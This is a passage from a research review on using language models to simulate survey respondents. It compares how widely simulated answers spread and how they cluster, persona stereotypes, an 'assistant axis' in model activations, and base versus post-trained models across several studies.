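These comparisons are loose, partly because the explained shares pool all pairs of people and questions, whereas 0.58 is the median over 49 separate questions. The questions differ greatly: the model explained 14.3% of deviations on the 16 questions with a five-point scale and 0.94% on the ten with a scale from 0 to 100. The pooled measure also penalizes the model for errors in predicting the average answer. When Ahn and colleagues removed those errors in the Megastudy, the later set of studies with the same participants, the explained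 share rose from 4.44% to 5.70%. That raises the implied ratio only from 0.21 to 0.24, still far below the median of 0.63. The ridge regression's 15.35% shows how much predictive information the records contain, but the language model should not be expected to match it, because only the regression had seen other people's answers to the question.

### Predicting Taiwanese voters

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* compares language models with supervised predictors on a different population, using a telephone survey of 1,206 people conducted after Taiwan's January 2024 elections. The researchers divided the questions into two sets before running anything. For each respondent, a model received five demographic facts and the answers to 28 questions, then predicted the answers to 14 others. Each predicted question was related to at least one of the 28. For example, a model predicting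 trust in political parties was given the respondent's answers about trust in other institutions.

The prompt also gave the share of the population choosing each option. These shares add no information about the individual, but they show the model how divided the public is, which should help it produce a realistic spread.

Three open models, Qwen3.5, gpt-oss and Gemma 3, predicted answers without any training on the survey. The main supervised baseline was a random forest given the same demographic facts and 28 answers as the models, trained on about 960 respondents at a time and tested on the rest. Always giving the most common answer matched 46.6% of real answers exactly. The random forest matched 58.3%, Qwen3.5 52.1%, gpt-oss 51.3% and Gemma 3 47.6%. A logistic regression given only the demographic facts matched 47.0%, so nearly all the useful information was in the 28 answers.

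All of the predictors narrowed the distribution. The study's "variance ratio" is a ratio of standard deviations, the same as the spread ratio. It averaged 0.85 for gpt-oss, 0.84 for Qwen3.5, 0.72 for the random forest, 0.67 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for the logistic regression, which had the least information to predict from. The ratio varied widely between questions.

| Question | gpt-oss | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 3 | Random forest |
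|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would a strong leader unchecked by parliament be good? | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Do you trust political parties? | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Does the government waste tax money? | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Did the Tsai government handle COVID-19 well? | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Do you like the Democratic Progressive Party? | 0.96 | 1.09 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Independence or unification with China? | 1.24 | 1.12 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

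The spread of answers stayed close to normal on the two clearly partisan questions, about the governing party and its handling of the pandemic. It shrank most on the question about strong leaders, which depends more on personal judgement. Many of the 28 answers reflect party loyalty, so they give a predictor a good basis for separating people on partisan questions but little basis on the others. The random forest shows the same contrast without any assistant training, which is the study's best evidence for the rival explanation that any predictor would show some narrowing.

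This is evidence of a shared pattern, but two predictors can be narrow for different reasons. All three language models had already been post-trained, so the results don't show how widely a base model would have spread its answers. The pattern also fails on the question about independence, where two of the language models spread their answers more widely than the public did. The three models averaged only 23% exact matches on that question, against 56% for the random forest. The study attributes this mainly to the difficulty of predicting an 11-point scale that captures several attitudes at once. The random forest's score suggests that the data contained enough information for better predictions, at least for a method that could learn from other respondents how people use the scale.

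The researchers also tested a version of each model with its refusal training removed. The spread ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.90 in gpt-oss, but fell from 0.84 to 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and from 0.67 to 0.45 in Gemma 3. Exact matches fell by 6.1 percentage points in gpt-oss and 2.3 in Gemma 3, and hardly changed in Qwen3.5. If learning to refuse were a general cause of narrow answers, removing it should have widened the spread in all three models. The result is only weak evidence about post-training as a whole, because these versions are still assistants and keep everything else they learned from example answers and preferences.

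### The claim that narrowing is inherent

Some researchers regard narrowing as inherent to generative models. Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, argue that people vary without limit while a model has a finite number of parameters, so the model must simplify, and it drops the variation between individuals. The peer-reviewed version, *When artificial intelligence makes everything similar* (2026), in the *Chinese Journal of Sociology*, keeps the claim that such models are "inherently prone" to regression toward the mean.

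In their main example, ChatGPT predicts the 2004 incomes of 6,041 Americans from a long-running survey. Given only age, race and gender, it predicted incomes that varied far less than the real ones. The predictions spread out when the researchers added occupation, and then earnings from five earlier years. Conditional means spread out in the same way as R² rises. But the researchers asked ChatGPT to predict each person's income, and a sensible prediction is close to the mean. Their result doesn't show that a model asked to answer as that person must also stay close to the mean, or that a model without assistant training would.

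The theoretical argument is weaker than the example. A model with a limited number of parameters can still represent how much people differ, even if it can't represent each person. If a million incomes follow a bell curve, a mean and a standard deviation are enough to reproduce their spread. Xie and Xie describe training as fitting the model's probabilities to the observed distribution, which includes the variation they say is lost.

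The paper also argues that a more detailed prompt usually increases total variance, because the variance between contexts grows by more than the variance within them shrinks. In a model with correct probabilities, the two changes cancel exactly, by the law of total variance. The observed increase is therefore a sign that ChatGPT was giving best guesses.

Low temperature settings do reduce variety. At a temperature of 0.5, a 60–40 split becomes about 69–31. Other common settings exclude unlikely words. These are choices about how to use a model, though, and users with access to the settings can change them.

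### Separating scarce information from training

Scarce information explains how narrow a best guess should be, but not why a model trained to reproduce the distribution of text should give best guesses at all. Post-training could be what makes it do so. The two explanations could therefore both be true, but they lead to different predictions.

The predictor that minimizes squared error gets group averages right. Its predictions for the people in a group average out to the group's real mean, so differences between groups keep their true size while individual differences within groups disappear. In Suchecki and Florès's European data, the models' answers varied more with the persona than human answers did. The persona explained 19% of the variance in human answers, so the best predictor would have a spread ratio and a correlation of 0.44. Variation due to the persona equalled 62% of the human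 variance in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% in GPT-5-mini, but the correlations with the matched people were only 0.28 and 0.26. Missing information cannot make the persona produce two or three times as much variance in a squared-error predictor's answers as in human answers. Suchecki and Florès add that existing research does not establish post-training as the cause of the narrowing in their models.

Answers can also be narrower than the available information warrants. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026), a language model gave nearly identical predictions of the 2024 American presidential vote for every respondent, whatever their demographics. Demographic groups vote differently, so even a weak predictor should have given them slightly different predictions. This might be because the model avoided naming a candidate or chose the most likely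 answer for everyone.

Comparing one model before and after post-training would separate the two explanations. The personas are equally uninformative both times, so if the software samples at temperature 1, scarcity of information alone would not change the spread. The correlation with real individuals helps show what kind of change occurred. If the personas explain 10% of the variance, training that turned an ideal sampler into an ideal best guesser would lower the spread ratio from 1 to 0.32 and raise the correlation from 0.10 to 0.32. Training that made the model stop using its personas would reduce the correlation to 0, regardless of its effect on the spread.

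## Clusters, stereotypes and the centre that simulated people share

Spread and correlation describe one question at a time, so they miss how a person's answers fit together. Many people want both strict limits on carbon emissions and lower taxes. A simulated population can match the human spread on both questions and still contain almost nobody who holds both views. Which combinations occur, and which answers they cluster around, also help identify the cause. Training as an assistant is a likelier explanation if simulated people cluster around the opinions the model gives when it has no persona than if they cluster around the public's average.

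### Measuring the shape of a population

Xiao and colleagues treat each respondent as a point in space. Their main test is a questionnaire with 44 personality statements, each rated from 1 to 5, so a person's answers are 44 coordinates and people who answer alike lie close together. Eight models answered as 1,144 fictional people. The human points came from the 2,058 participants in Twin-2K-500.

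Coverage is the share of the human range that the simulated people reach. Around each human respondent j, draw a sphere whose radius r_k(j) is the distance to that person's k-th nearest human neighbour. With N human respondents,

coverage = (number of respondents j with a simulated person within r_k(j)) / N.

Uniformity concerns whether the simulated people are scattered or bunched. The Hopkins statistic, H, compares two distances. Let u be the distance from a randomly placed point to the nearest simulated person, and w the distance from a randomly chosen simulated person to their nearest neighbour. Summing over equal numbers of each,

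H = Σu / (Σu + Σw).

If people are scattered at random, the two sums are similar and H is about 0.5. If they form tight clusters, neighbours are close together and most random points fall in the gaps between clusters, so H approaches 1.

Complexity estimates in how many independent ways neighbouring people differ. On a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within reach, on a flat surface it quadruples it, and in d dimensions it multiplies it by 2^d. The distances to a person's k nearest neighbours, r₁ to r_k, therefore contain an estimate of d:

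d = −1 / [average of log(r_i / r_k) for i = 1 to k − 1].

A result near 1 means that neighbours differ along a single line, for instance from slightly to very talkative. One measure alone can mislead, since Xiao and colleagues show that a single line threaded through a cloud of human points can reach a coverage of 0.89.

### Eight models and one personality test

The table adds three measures. "Options in use" is 1/Σp², where p is the share of personas choosing an option. It equals 1 if all personas give the same answer and 5 if all five options are equally popular. Each description set five personality traits at low, neutral or high, and "trait match" is the rank correlation between the assigned level and the score. The last column gives the distance between high and low personas in standard deviations.

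| Population | Options in use | Coverage | Complexity | H | Trait match | High–low gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.69 | 1.00 | 14.4 | 0.57 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.36 | 0.47 | 5.3 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.98 | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.02 | 0.44 | 5.8 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.23 | 0.64 | 5.1 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 1.36 | 0.16 | 4.6 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
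| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 2.35 | 0.56 | 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B | 3.58 | 0.38 | 6.8 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 4.49 | 0.06 | 22.3 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

The last four are role-play models, which their developers trained further to portray characters. Seven of the eight models produced populations that were more clustered than the human population and at most about half as complex. Qwen3-4B reached 80% of the human neighbourhoods, but its simulated people differed from their neighbours in only half as many ways as real people did. CoSER-Llama-8B chose the middle option, 3, 83.7% of the time and never chose 2 or 4.

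MiniMax-M2-Her, by contrast, produced a population that was more complex than the human one and showed no clustering, but reached only 6% of the human neighbourhoods. Much of this variety looks like noise, because random answers would also fill many dimensions without forming clusters, and the model followed its assigned traits poorly. A separate task, in which each model introduced itself three times as each persona, supports this reading. Only 17% of the variation in the language of MiniMax-M2-Her's introductions came from differences between personas, and the rest came from differences between attempts at the same persona.

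When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, coverage and complexity rose slowly but stayed far below the human values, and H moved further from 0.5.

Some of the clustering may come from the personas. When descriptions allow only three levels of each trait, a model that follows them accurately will tend to produce separate groups, whereas real people vary continuously. This probably doesn't explain all the clustering, because Qwen3-32B's answers also formed clusters when the model received profiles of the 2,058 real participants.

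### Faithful and polarized

The models that followed their persona descriptions most closely also exaggerated them most. Every model with a trait match above 0.9 put high and low personas more than 6 within-group standard deviations apart, so the two groups' scores hardly overlap. Xiao and colleagues compare this with differences between human groups on the same traits, which are usually between 0.1 and 0.5 standard deviations. They conclude that a model can rank its personas correctly just by pushing them to opposite ends of the scale.

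However, the human benchmark of 0.5 is too low for this comparison. Ordinary human groups are not defined by the trait on which they are compared, but each persona's description stated its level of the trait that the questions then measured. A fairer comparison would sort people by their own scores. If those scores follow a bell curve, the averages of the top and bottom thirds are about 4 within-group standard deviations apart. The personas' gaps of 8 to 14 are still larger, so the exaggeration is real, but it is closer to a factor of two or three than to the twelve or more that the original benchmark implies.

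On personality, then, simulated people form a few types, with little variation inside each, rather than all converging on one average person. When the same personas rated 131 moral dilemmas on a five-point scale, however, their political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's answers. Simulated conservatives and liberals judged much alike, which is close to the average persona effect. But the prompt told the model to judge as "an impartial, third-person observer", which may have reduced the influence of the persona's politics.

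The ranking of models also changed with the task. CoSER-Llama-8B, the most clustered model on personality, had the highest complexity on the dilemmas and used 4.27 of the five options. Qwen3-4B used 1.20, and on 17 dilemmas it gave every persona the same answer. Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to the dilemmas, so it is unknown which model came closer to people. In the self-introductions, models usually mentioned a persona's gender (89% of texts, averaged over models) and country (86%), but seldom age (30%) or social class (23%). A society simulated this way would therefore show differences in nationality much more clearly than differences in class.

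Training models specifically to play characters lowered their coverage. Further supervised fine-tuning on literary characters turned Llama-3.1-8B into CoSER-Llama-8B and cut its coverage from 0.47 to 0.16. Its trait match fell too. The same kind of training turned Qwen3-32B into CoSER-Qwen-32B and lowered its coverage from 0.64 to 0.56. HER-32B, which adds reinforcement learning, recovered some complexity, but its coverage was only 0.38. The comparison between these last two models is approximate, because Xiao and colleagues trained CoSER-Qwen-32B themselves to imitate HER-32B's intermediate stage. Both starting models were already assistants, so these results don't measure the effect of the original post-training.

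### Opinions that follow the party

Researchers were describing simulated people as stereotypes before they had measures of population shape. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) drew on scholarship that defines a caricature as a depiction that makes its subject recognizable and exaggerates it. They tested the first condition by training a classifier to tell a persona's replies from those of an unspecified "person". For the second, they placed replies on a scale where 0 is what the model writes about a topic with no persona and 1 is what it writes as a persona with no topic. A reply near 1 reflects the persona's identity more than the question. When asked to write as a nonbinary person about computers and electronics, GPT-4 focused on identity. Its replies were most prone to caricature for political and marginalized racial groups, and on general, uncontroversial topics.

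Caricature exaggerates the differences between groups and the average persona effect shrinks them, but both remove the differences between individuals within a group. Caricature can also make a persona's opinions predictable from one another, if its politics settle every answer. Political scientists call this predictability "constraint", and since the 1960s they have found it to be weak among most citizens, who form their views issue by issue.

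*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, on 52 attitude questions. One of its two measures of constraint is the share of variance that a single underlying dimension can explain. The simulated people showed substantially more constraint than the real ones. Controlling for the persona's traits reduced constraint far more in the models than in the humans, so the persona description was producing much of the models' constraint. The models also lacked the weaker patterns that cut across the main division in human opinion.

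In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) measured how much of this comes from party loyalty. They gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American respondents to three surveys. The table shows the results, as multiples of the human values, for a survey on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes.

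| Measure (human value = 1) | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Standard deviation within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

A lack of information does not explain this pattern, because best guesses made from little information would keep the gap between the parties at its true size. Always choosing the most likely answer does not explain it for Qwen and Gemma either, because the researchers drew each answer from the model's probabilities. They also drew the answers one at a time, so only the description linked a simulated person's opinions. GPT-6.1-Sol's results are harder to interpret. It was the most extreme model on every measure, but it answered all the questions in a single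 reply, which may have made its answers more consistent.

*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) tested 18 models against a large survey of American voters and found the same reliance on party across every issue it examined. The models used other characteristics much less, and their predictions were worse for people who don't fit the usual pattern, such as Black Republicans. Party stereotypes are least informative about these people, so simulations are weakest for the groups that researchers with few real respondents would most want to simulate.

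Simulated respondents are also too consistent outside politics. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026), their belief in misinformation and their willingness to share it were far more strongly associated than in human data. Real people sometimes share a story they doubt, for social or emotional reasons.

Models also don't always reproduce the right stereotype. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) put questions from two Korean national surveys to 640 Korean personas, mainly using the model GPT-6-sol. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, the personas matched the direction of the human difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times, with 10 ties. Personas within a group also differed little from one another, even though each had its own written life story. On a question that asks for two choices, two personas of the same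 sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real people.

### Three possible centres

Simulated people could share a centre without resembling the average member of the public, despite the phrase "average persona". Suppose people rate a proposal from 1 to 5, and 40% answer 1, 15% answer 2, 10% answer 3, 15% answer 4 and 20% answer 5. Simulated answers could cluster around the population average of 2.6, the most popular answer of 1, or the rating the assistant would give if asked for its own, which might be 4.

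A simulated population could cluster around any of these points, each suggesting a different mechanism. Clustering around the population average would suggest that the model is making best guesses. Clustering around the majority view would suggest that it is giving the most likely answer, or that training has amplified majority preferences. Clustering around the assistant's own answer would suggest that the assistant's trained character influences its answers even when it is given a persona. This last mechanism is the hardest to identify, because the model's answers without a persona also reflect its pre-training text.

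Earlier results support different accounts of the shared centre. Simulated item means track human ones fairly well, which fits a centre at the population average and, on questions where most people lean the same way, one at the majority view. Digital twins' answers were closer to those the model gave without a persona than to those of the people they represented, which favours the assistant's character as the centre. The American studies count against any single centre because partisan personas cluster around two. They fit a version of the majority view in which the model exaggerates the prevailing opinion within each party.

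Jang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by asking GPT-6-sol the same questions with and without personas. Each question offered two positions, and the table gives the percentage choosing the first.

| Question | Full persona | Demographics only | No persona | Human survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental priority | 90 | 95 | 100 | 68 |
| Environmental means | 43 | 38 | 18 | 54 |
| Climate strategy | 97 | 89 | 1 | 70 |
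| Climate technology | 12 | 76 | 100 | 51 |
| Work and family | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| Education and care | 79 | 90 | 100 | 58 |
| Economic support | 11 | 15 | 0 | 56 |
| Housing | 98 | 97 | 49 | 53 |

An individual cannot give an average answer to a question with two options, so these data can test only the other two candidates. A majority of the public chose the first position on each of the eight questions, and most full personas chose it on five. The model without a persona took a clear side on seven questions, and most full personas took the same side on five of those. The model's own answer opposed the public's on three questions, and only these can separate the two candidates. Most full personas agreed with the model on environmental means and economic support, and with the public on climate strategy.

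Neither candidate explains the climate technology result. The public was evenly divided and the model without a persona always chose the first position, yet 88% of full personas chose the second. Personas with only demographic details mostly chose the first, so something in the life stories moved most of them to the second. On housing, demographic details alone turned an even split into near-unanimity, while telling the model only that it was a Korean citizen left the split even. A description can therefore create agreement found in neither the public nor the model's own answers. On average, though, demographic details reduced the gap between the answers and the survey from 41 to 30 percentage points. Adding life stories did not reduce it further.

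### When the centre is an artefact of the questionnaire

The model's even split on housing may reflect the order of the two positions rather than an opinion. The researchers ran it at temperature zero and shuffled that order, so a model that chose by order alone would also come out near 50%. Such a pattern can make a model look like an average person when its answers don't depend on the questions.

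Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested for such habits in 56 instruction-tuned models. They used a 300-item personality questionnaire that approaches each trait from both sides. Agreeing with "I worry about things" indicates neuroticism, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" indicates its absence. Let F be a respondent's average rating on the first kind of item, R the average on the second, and m the midpoint of the scale. Then

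trait = m + (F − R)/2 and bias = (F + R)/2 − m.

Bias here means a tendency to give high or low ratings regardless of the statement's content. A model that answers 4 to everything on a scale from 1 to 5 has a bias of +1 and a trait score of exactly 3, the midpoint, for all five traits. The scoring makes a model with no discernible personality look perfectly moderate. Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every item, and the models as a group clustered near the midpoint of every trait.

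The correlation ρ between F and R across respondents shows how much of the variance among respondents comes from the trait and how much from bias. The trait moves F and R in opposite directions and bias moves them together, so bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance. Among 20,993 people, ρ ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 over the five traits, so bias accounted for 9–16% of the variance. Among the models, ρ ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, so bias accounted for 81–90%.

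Meyer and colleagues doubt that post-training explains the bias. They argue that an assistant trained to please people should tend to agree, but some models leaned towards high ratings and others towards low ones. This is evidence against one trained habit common to all the models, but not against a common character, because a trait that all 56 models share would create no differences between them. A common character should instead affect where the models' scores fall on the scale, but a strong response bias would also put them near the midpoint. Meyer and colleagues tested no base models, so their study cannot show whether the bias existed before post-training.

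Meyer and colleagues also tested every model as itself, without personas. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about simulated people in *The Unsampled Truth*. They gave 13 small models five different personas and reworded each part of the prompt in five ways that kept its meaning. On a substantial share of the personality items, changes that should not have mattered, such as the symbols labelling the options, altered the answers more than a change of persona did. The two studies therefore raise a fourth possibility, that some of the shared centre comes from how a model fills in a form, and favour none of the three candidate explanations. The proprietary models in Meyer and colleagues' sample had about half the average bias of the open ones (0.23 against 0.48), so this explanation is weaker for the systems that companies are most likely to use.

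### The assistant among other characters

Questionnaires reveal a model's character only through its answers, but researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 characters, from a consultant to a ghost, and recorded 1,200 answers per character. They averaged the activations over each character's answers to give that character a position in a space of possible personas, then looked for the direction along which the characters differed most.

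That direction was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lay towards one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters towards the other. When the models answered as themselves, their position was within 3% of the edge of the range at the consultants' end, but intermediate on the other main directions. The assistant is therefore an unusual character rather than the average of those a model can play. The traits closest to it include being calm, methodical and conscientious.

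Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the difference between the assistant's position and the average position of the other characters. They tested its effect by adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering. Without steering, the models often kept their own identity in roles close to the assistant's. When Qwen was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it wrote that Alibaba had developed it. When it was steered away from the assistant, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo.

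This is the best evidence that a trained character can override a persona, and it favours the third candidate, but it bears only indirectly on surveys. Lu and colleagues measured whether a model claimed to be the character, and did not test whether its opinions became more varied or more accurate. The axis also extends to characters as unusual as ghosts and leviathans, and the differences between a Polish teacher and a Polish farmer may lie mostly along other directions.

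A model seems to keep more of its assistant behaviour when it plays a role than when it writes a story. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, to compare three situations in Gemma-3-4B. The model answered as itself, played one of four roles (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or wrote a story. They identified features that bring out assistant-like behaviour when strengthened, five in the middle layer and two in the later one. These features remained partly active during role-play and were inactive during stories. Persona prompts usually tell a model that it is someone, as in the role-play condition, so some of the assistant may remain in every simulated respondent. The evidence is thin, though, because it rests on so few features, and two of the roles, the robot and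 the dog, are poor substitutes for survey respondents.

If the assistant's character is the shared centre, moving a model away from it should make simulated people more individual. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*. They wanted models to imitate the people who use assistants, which models typically do too politely and cooperatively. In Qwen 3.5 9B, they found a direction that separates the user's point of view from the assistant's and points away from most of the assistant-like traits they measured. Steering along it made the model's messages shorter and more casual, like those of real users.

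When the model played a student struggling with mathematics, the same steering made it express too much doubt. Real students expressed doubt in 34% of their messages, the unsteered model in 39% and the strongly steered model in 57%. Steering also blurred the differences between students. The researchers gave the model individual profiles and had another model rank the conversations by how clearly they expressed each profile. Unsteered conversations most often ranked first, and the most strongly steered ones most often ranked last. Steering away from the assistant thus produced another shared character, a generic confused student. Removing the assistant's influence and restoring individuality appear to be separate problems, at least when every simulated person gets the same fixed adjustment.

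The axis exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the answers that the assistant version had written, and the main directions of variation were nearly identical in the two models. Because both processed the same text, this shows that the base model can represent the differences between characters, not that it would produce them. In a more informative test, they steered two base models along the axis taken from their assistant versions and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training builds its assistant mainly from helpful human characters the base model already contains, and that it "only loosely tethers" the model to them. If that tether makes simulated people more alike, the same personas should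 differ more in the base model.

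## Base models compared with their post-trained versions

If post-training ties a model to its assistant character, the same personas should produce more varied answers in the base model than in the assistant built from it. Comparing these two models gives better evidence about what causes narrow answers than comparing an assistant with people, because the models have much more in common. They share the same architecture, size and original training text, and can be given the same personas, so none of these can explain a difference between their answers.

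Base models follow instructions unreliably, so researchers sometimes collect their answers by a different method from the one they use for post-trained models. Any difference in the answers then combines the effects of training and method. Comparing only the base model and the final post-trained version also doesn't show which stage of post-training is responsible.

Outsiders can run this comparison only if the developer has released the base model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. That rules out Claude and GPT-4.1, the model behind many of the digital twins, so researchers rely on open model families such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the Allen Institute's OLMo.

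### Different people or the same indecision

A population can give varied answers because its members hold different views, or because they all waver between the same few answers. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tried to separate these possibilities by comparing the variation within each simulated person with the variation across the population. They tested five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair had gone through preference training, which they call alignment. The other had not, though it had usually had some fine-tuning. In four of the pairs, the preferences came from AI systems rather than people.

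In one task, the models named the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". Each of 150 simulated participants answered twice, as people had done in an earlier experiment. For a given word, let I be the perceptual distance between one participant's two colours, and P the average distance between colours from different participants. The measure of diversity is

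d = average over participants of |I − P| / √2.

The measure d is low when everyone draws on the same range of colours, because one person's two answers then differ (I) about as much as two people's answers do (P). It is high when people have distinct and steady associations, because I is then well below P. Noise can also raise d, since random variation in I increases the average absolute difference. This may help explain why, in the Kempner Institute's account of this research, shuffled text increased diversity more than personas did.

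Human participants scored 15.82, and no model scored close to that. Models with preference training scored 0.495 lower on average than those without it, a small difference compared with the human score if both are on the same scale. The Gemma pair did not follow this pattern when the researchers varied the temperature.

In the other task, people and models judged which of two items was more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The items were ten animals or ten American politicians. A clustering method then estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each item. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Only a few models, none of them preference-trained, reached the human level. Most models showed no more diversity about politicians than about animals. Preference training lowered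 the probability by 0.079 on average.

The models' answers still varied. Two randomly chosen people made the same judgements about half the time, and two simulated participants agreed about as often or less. But the simulated disagreements rarely formed consistent clusters, so they looked more like random variation than different ways of thinking about animals or politicians.

Murthy and colleagues couldn't measure the full effect of post-training, because the only true base model they tested, Llama 2 7B, gave so many invalid answers that they dropped it from both tasks. Their results instead estimate what preference training adds to other fine-tuning, by comparing pairs of models with and without it. They had four complete pairs in the similarity task but only three in the colour task, where they also dropped Tulu, an instruction-tuned model. The estimate is also imperfect because the two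 models in a pair are not always successive versions of one model. For example, Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr-Mistral were both fine-tuned from Mistral 7B, but they may have been trained on different example answers.

### Consensus and disagreement in SimBench

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested base models on a much wider range of questions. The benchmark combines 20 datasets, from opinion surveys and personality tests to gambles and moral dilemmas, with participants from more than 130 countries. A model receives a description of a whole group, such as crowd workers in the United States, and predicts what share of the group chose each option.

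The score depends on the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. If P is the human distribution, Q the model's prediction and U an even split between the options,

S = 100 × [1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)].

A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even split scores 0. Suppose 70% of people agree with a statement and 30% disagree. A prediction of 60–40 is off by 0.1, half the even split's error of 0.2, so it scores 50. A prediction of 95–5 is off by 0.25 and scores −25.

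This formula is undefined when people's answers are evenly split, because the denominator is zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average TVD(P, U) over the whole dataset. A model that always splits its answers evenly still averages 0 over the dataset, but it scores higher on questions that divide people than on questions where they agree.

The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9. The published scores include 13 base models with a post-trained counterpart of the same size. Post-training raised the score in seven of these pairs and lowered it in six, all with 13 billion parameters or fewer. The table shows the smallest and largest pairs in each family.

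| Family | Smallest pair | Base | Post-trained | Largest pair | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3B | 8.8 | −12.0 | 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 4.1 | −0.2 | 70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | −0.7 | −1.9 | 27B | 5.5 | 18.3 |
| OLMo 2 | 7B | 2.6 | −21.4 | 32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |

The effect also depended on how far people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by normalized entropy, the entropy of the human answers divided by its maximum, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when answers are evenly split. On questions where people largely agreed, post-training brought gains of up to 40 points. The gain shrank as disagreement rose, disappeared near an entropy of 0.8, and became a loss on the most divided questions. On a yes-or-no question, a 76–24 split has an entropy of about 0.8 and a 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.97, so many of the controversies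 pollsters care about fall in the range where base models did better.

The correlation between entropy and the gain from post-training was −0.942. In the first version of *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) sorted the data into 25 bins by entropy and averaged the gains within each bin, which removed most of the variation between individual questions. The correlation therefore shows that the average trend is close to a straight line, but not that disagreement determines the effect on any particular question. In their regression on more than 200,000 individual predictions, the dataset, the model and human entropy together explained only 17% of the variation in error.

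Hu and colleagues also estimated how much of the effect of post-training comes from narrower predictions. In their regressions, post-training lowered the normalized entropy of a model's predictions by 0.11, and an increase of 1 in normalized entropy was associated with a score 15.6 points higher. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives a loss of 1.74 points from reduced entropy. With entropy held constant, post-training was associated with a gain of 6.46 points, which they attribute mainly to better instruction following, so the net effect is a gain of 4.72 points.

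Hu and colleagues call this a causal analysis and connect the loss to theories in which reward-based training concentrates a model on a single best answer. But they did not vary entropy independently of everything else, so the estimate depends on the regressions including every important factor. They clearly omit one, the method of collecting answers, which differed between base models and post-trained models. The 6.46 points therefore include any effect of that difference.

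### Predicting individual responses in Psych-201

Binz and colleagues evaluated base and post-trained models with the same method, and the base models did better in almost every comparison. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychological experiments. Each record is a transcript of one participant's whole session, including the instructions, the material shown and every response. In one experiment, participants pressed one key if a string such as "seaplane" was an English word and another if it was not.

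A model reads the transcript up to a response and assigns a probability to what the person did. Its score is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over responses, so lower is better. Binz and colleagues express the difference between a base model and its post-trained version as Cohen's d, the difference in average score divided by the standard deviation. They calculate d for each experiment and average it over experiments.

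| Type of post-training | Average disadvantage against the base model (d) |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.11 |
| Reasoning, which rewards correct answers reached step by step | 0.14 |
| Vision, which adds the ability to process images | 0.07 |

Even an effect of 0.2 is small by the usual convention, but the direction was consistent across model sizes and across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. The disadvantage was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Further training does not always reduce accuracy. Centaur, a model trained on records of human behaviour, predicted people better than its base model did.

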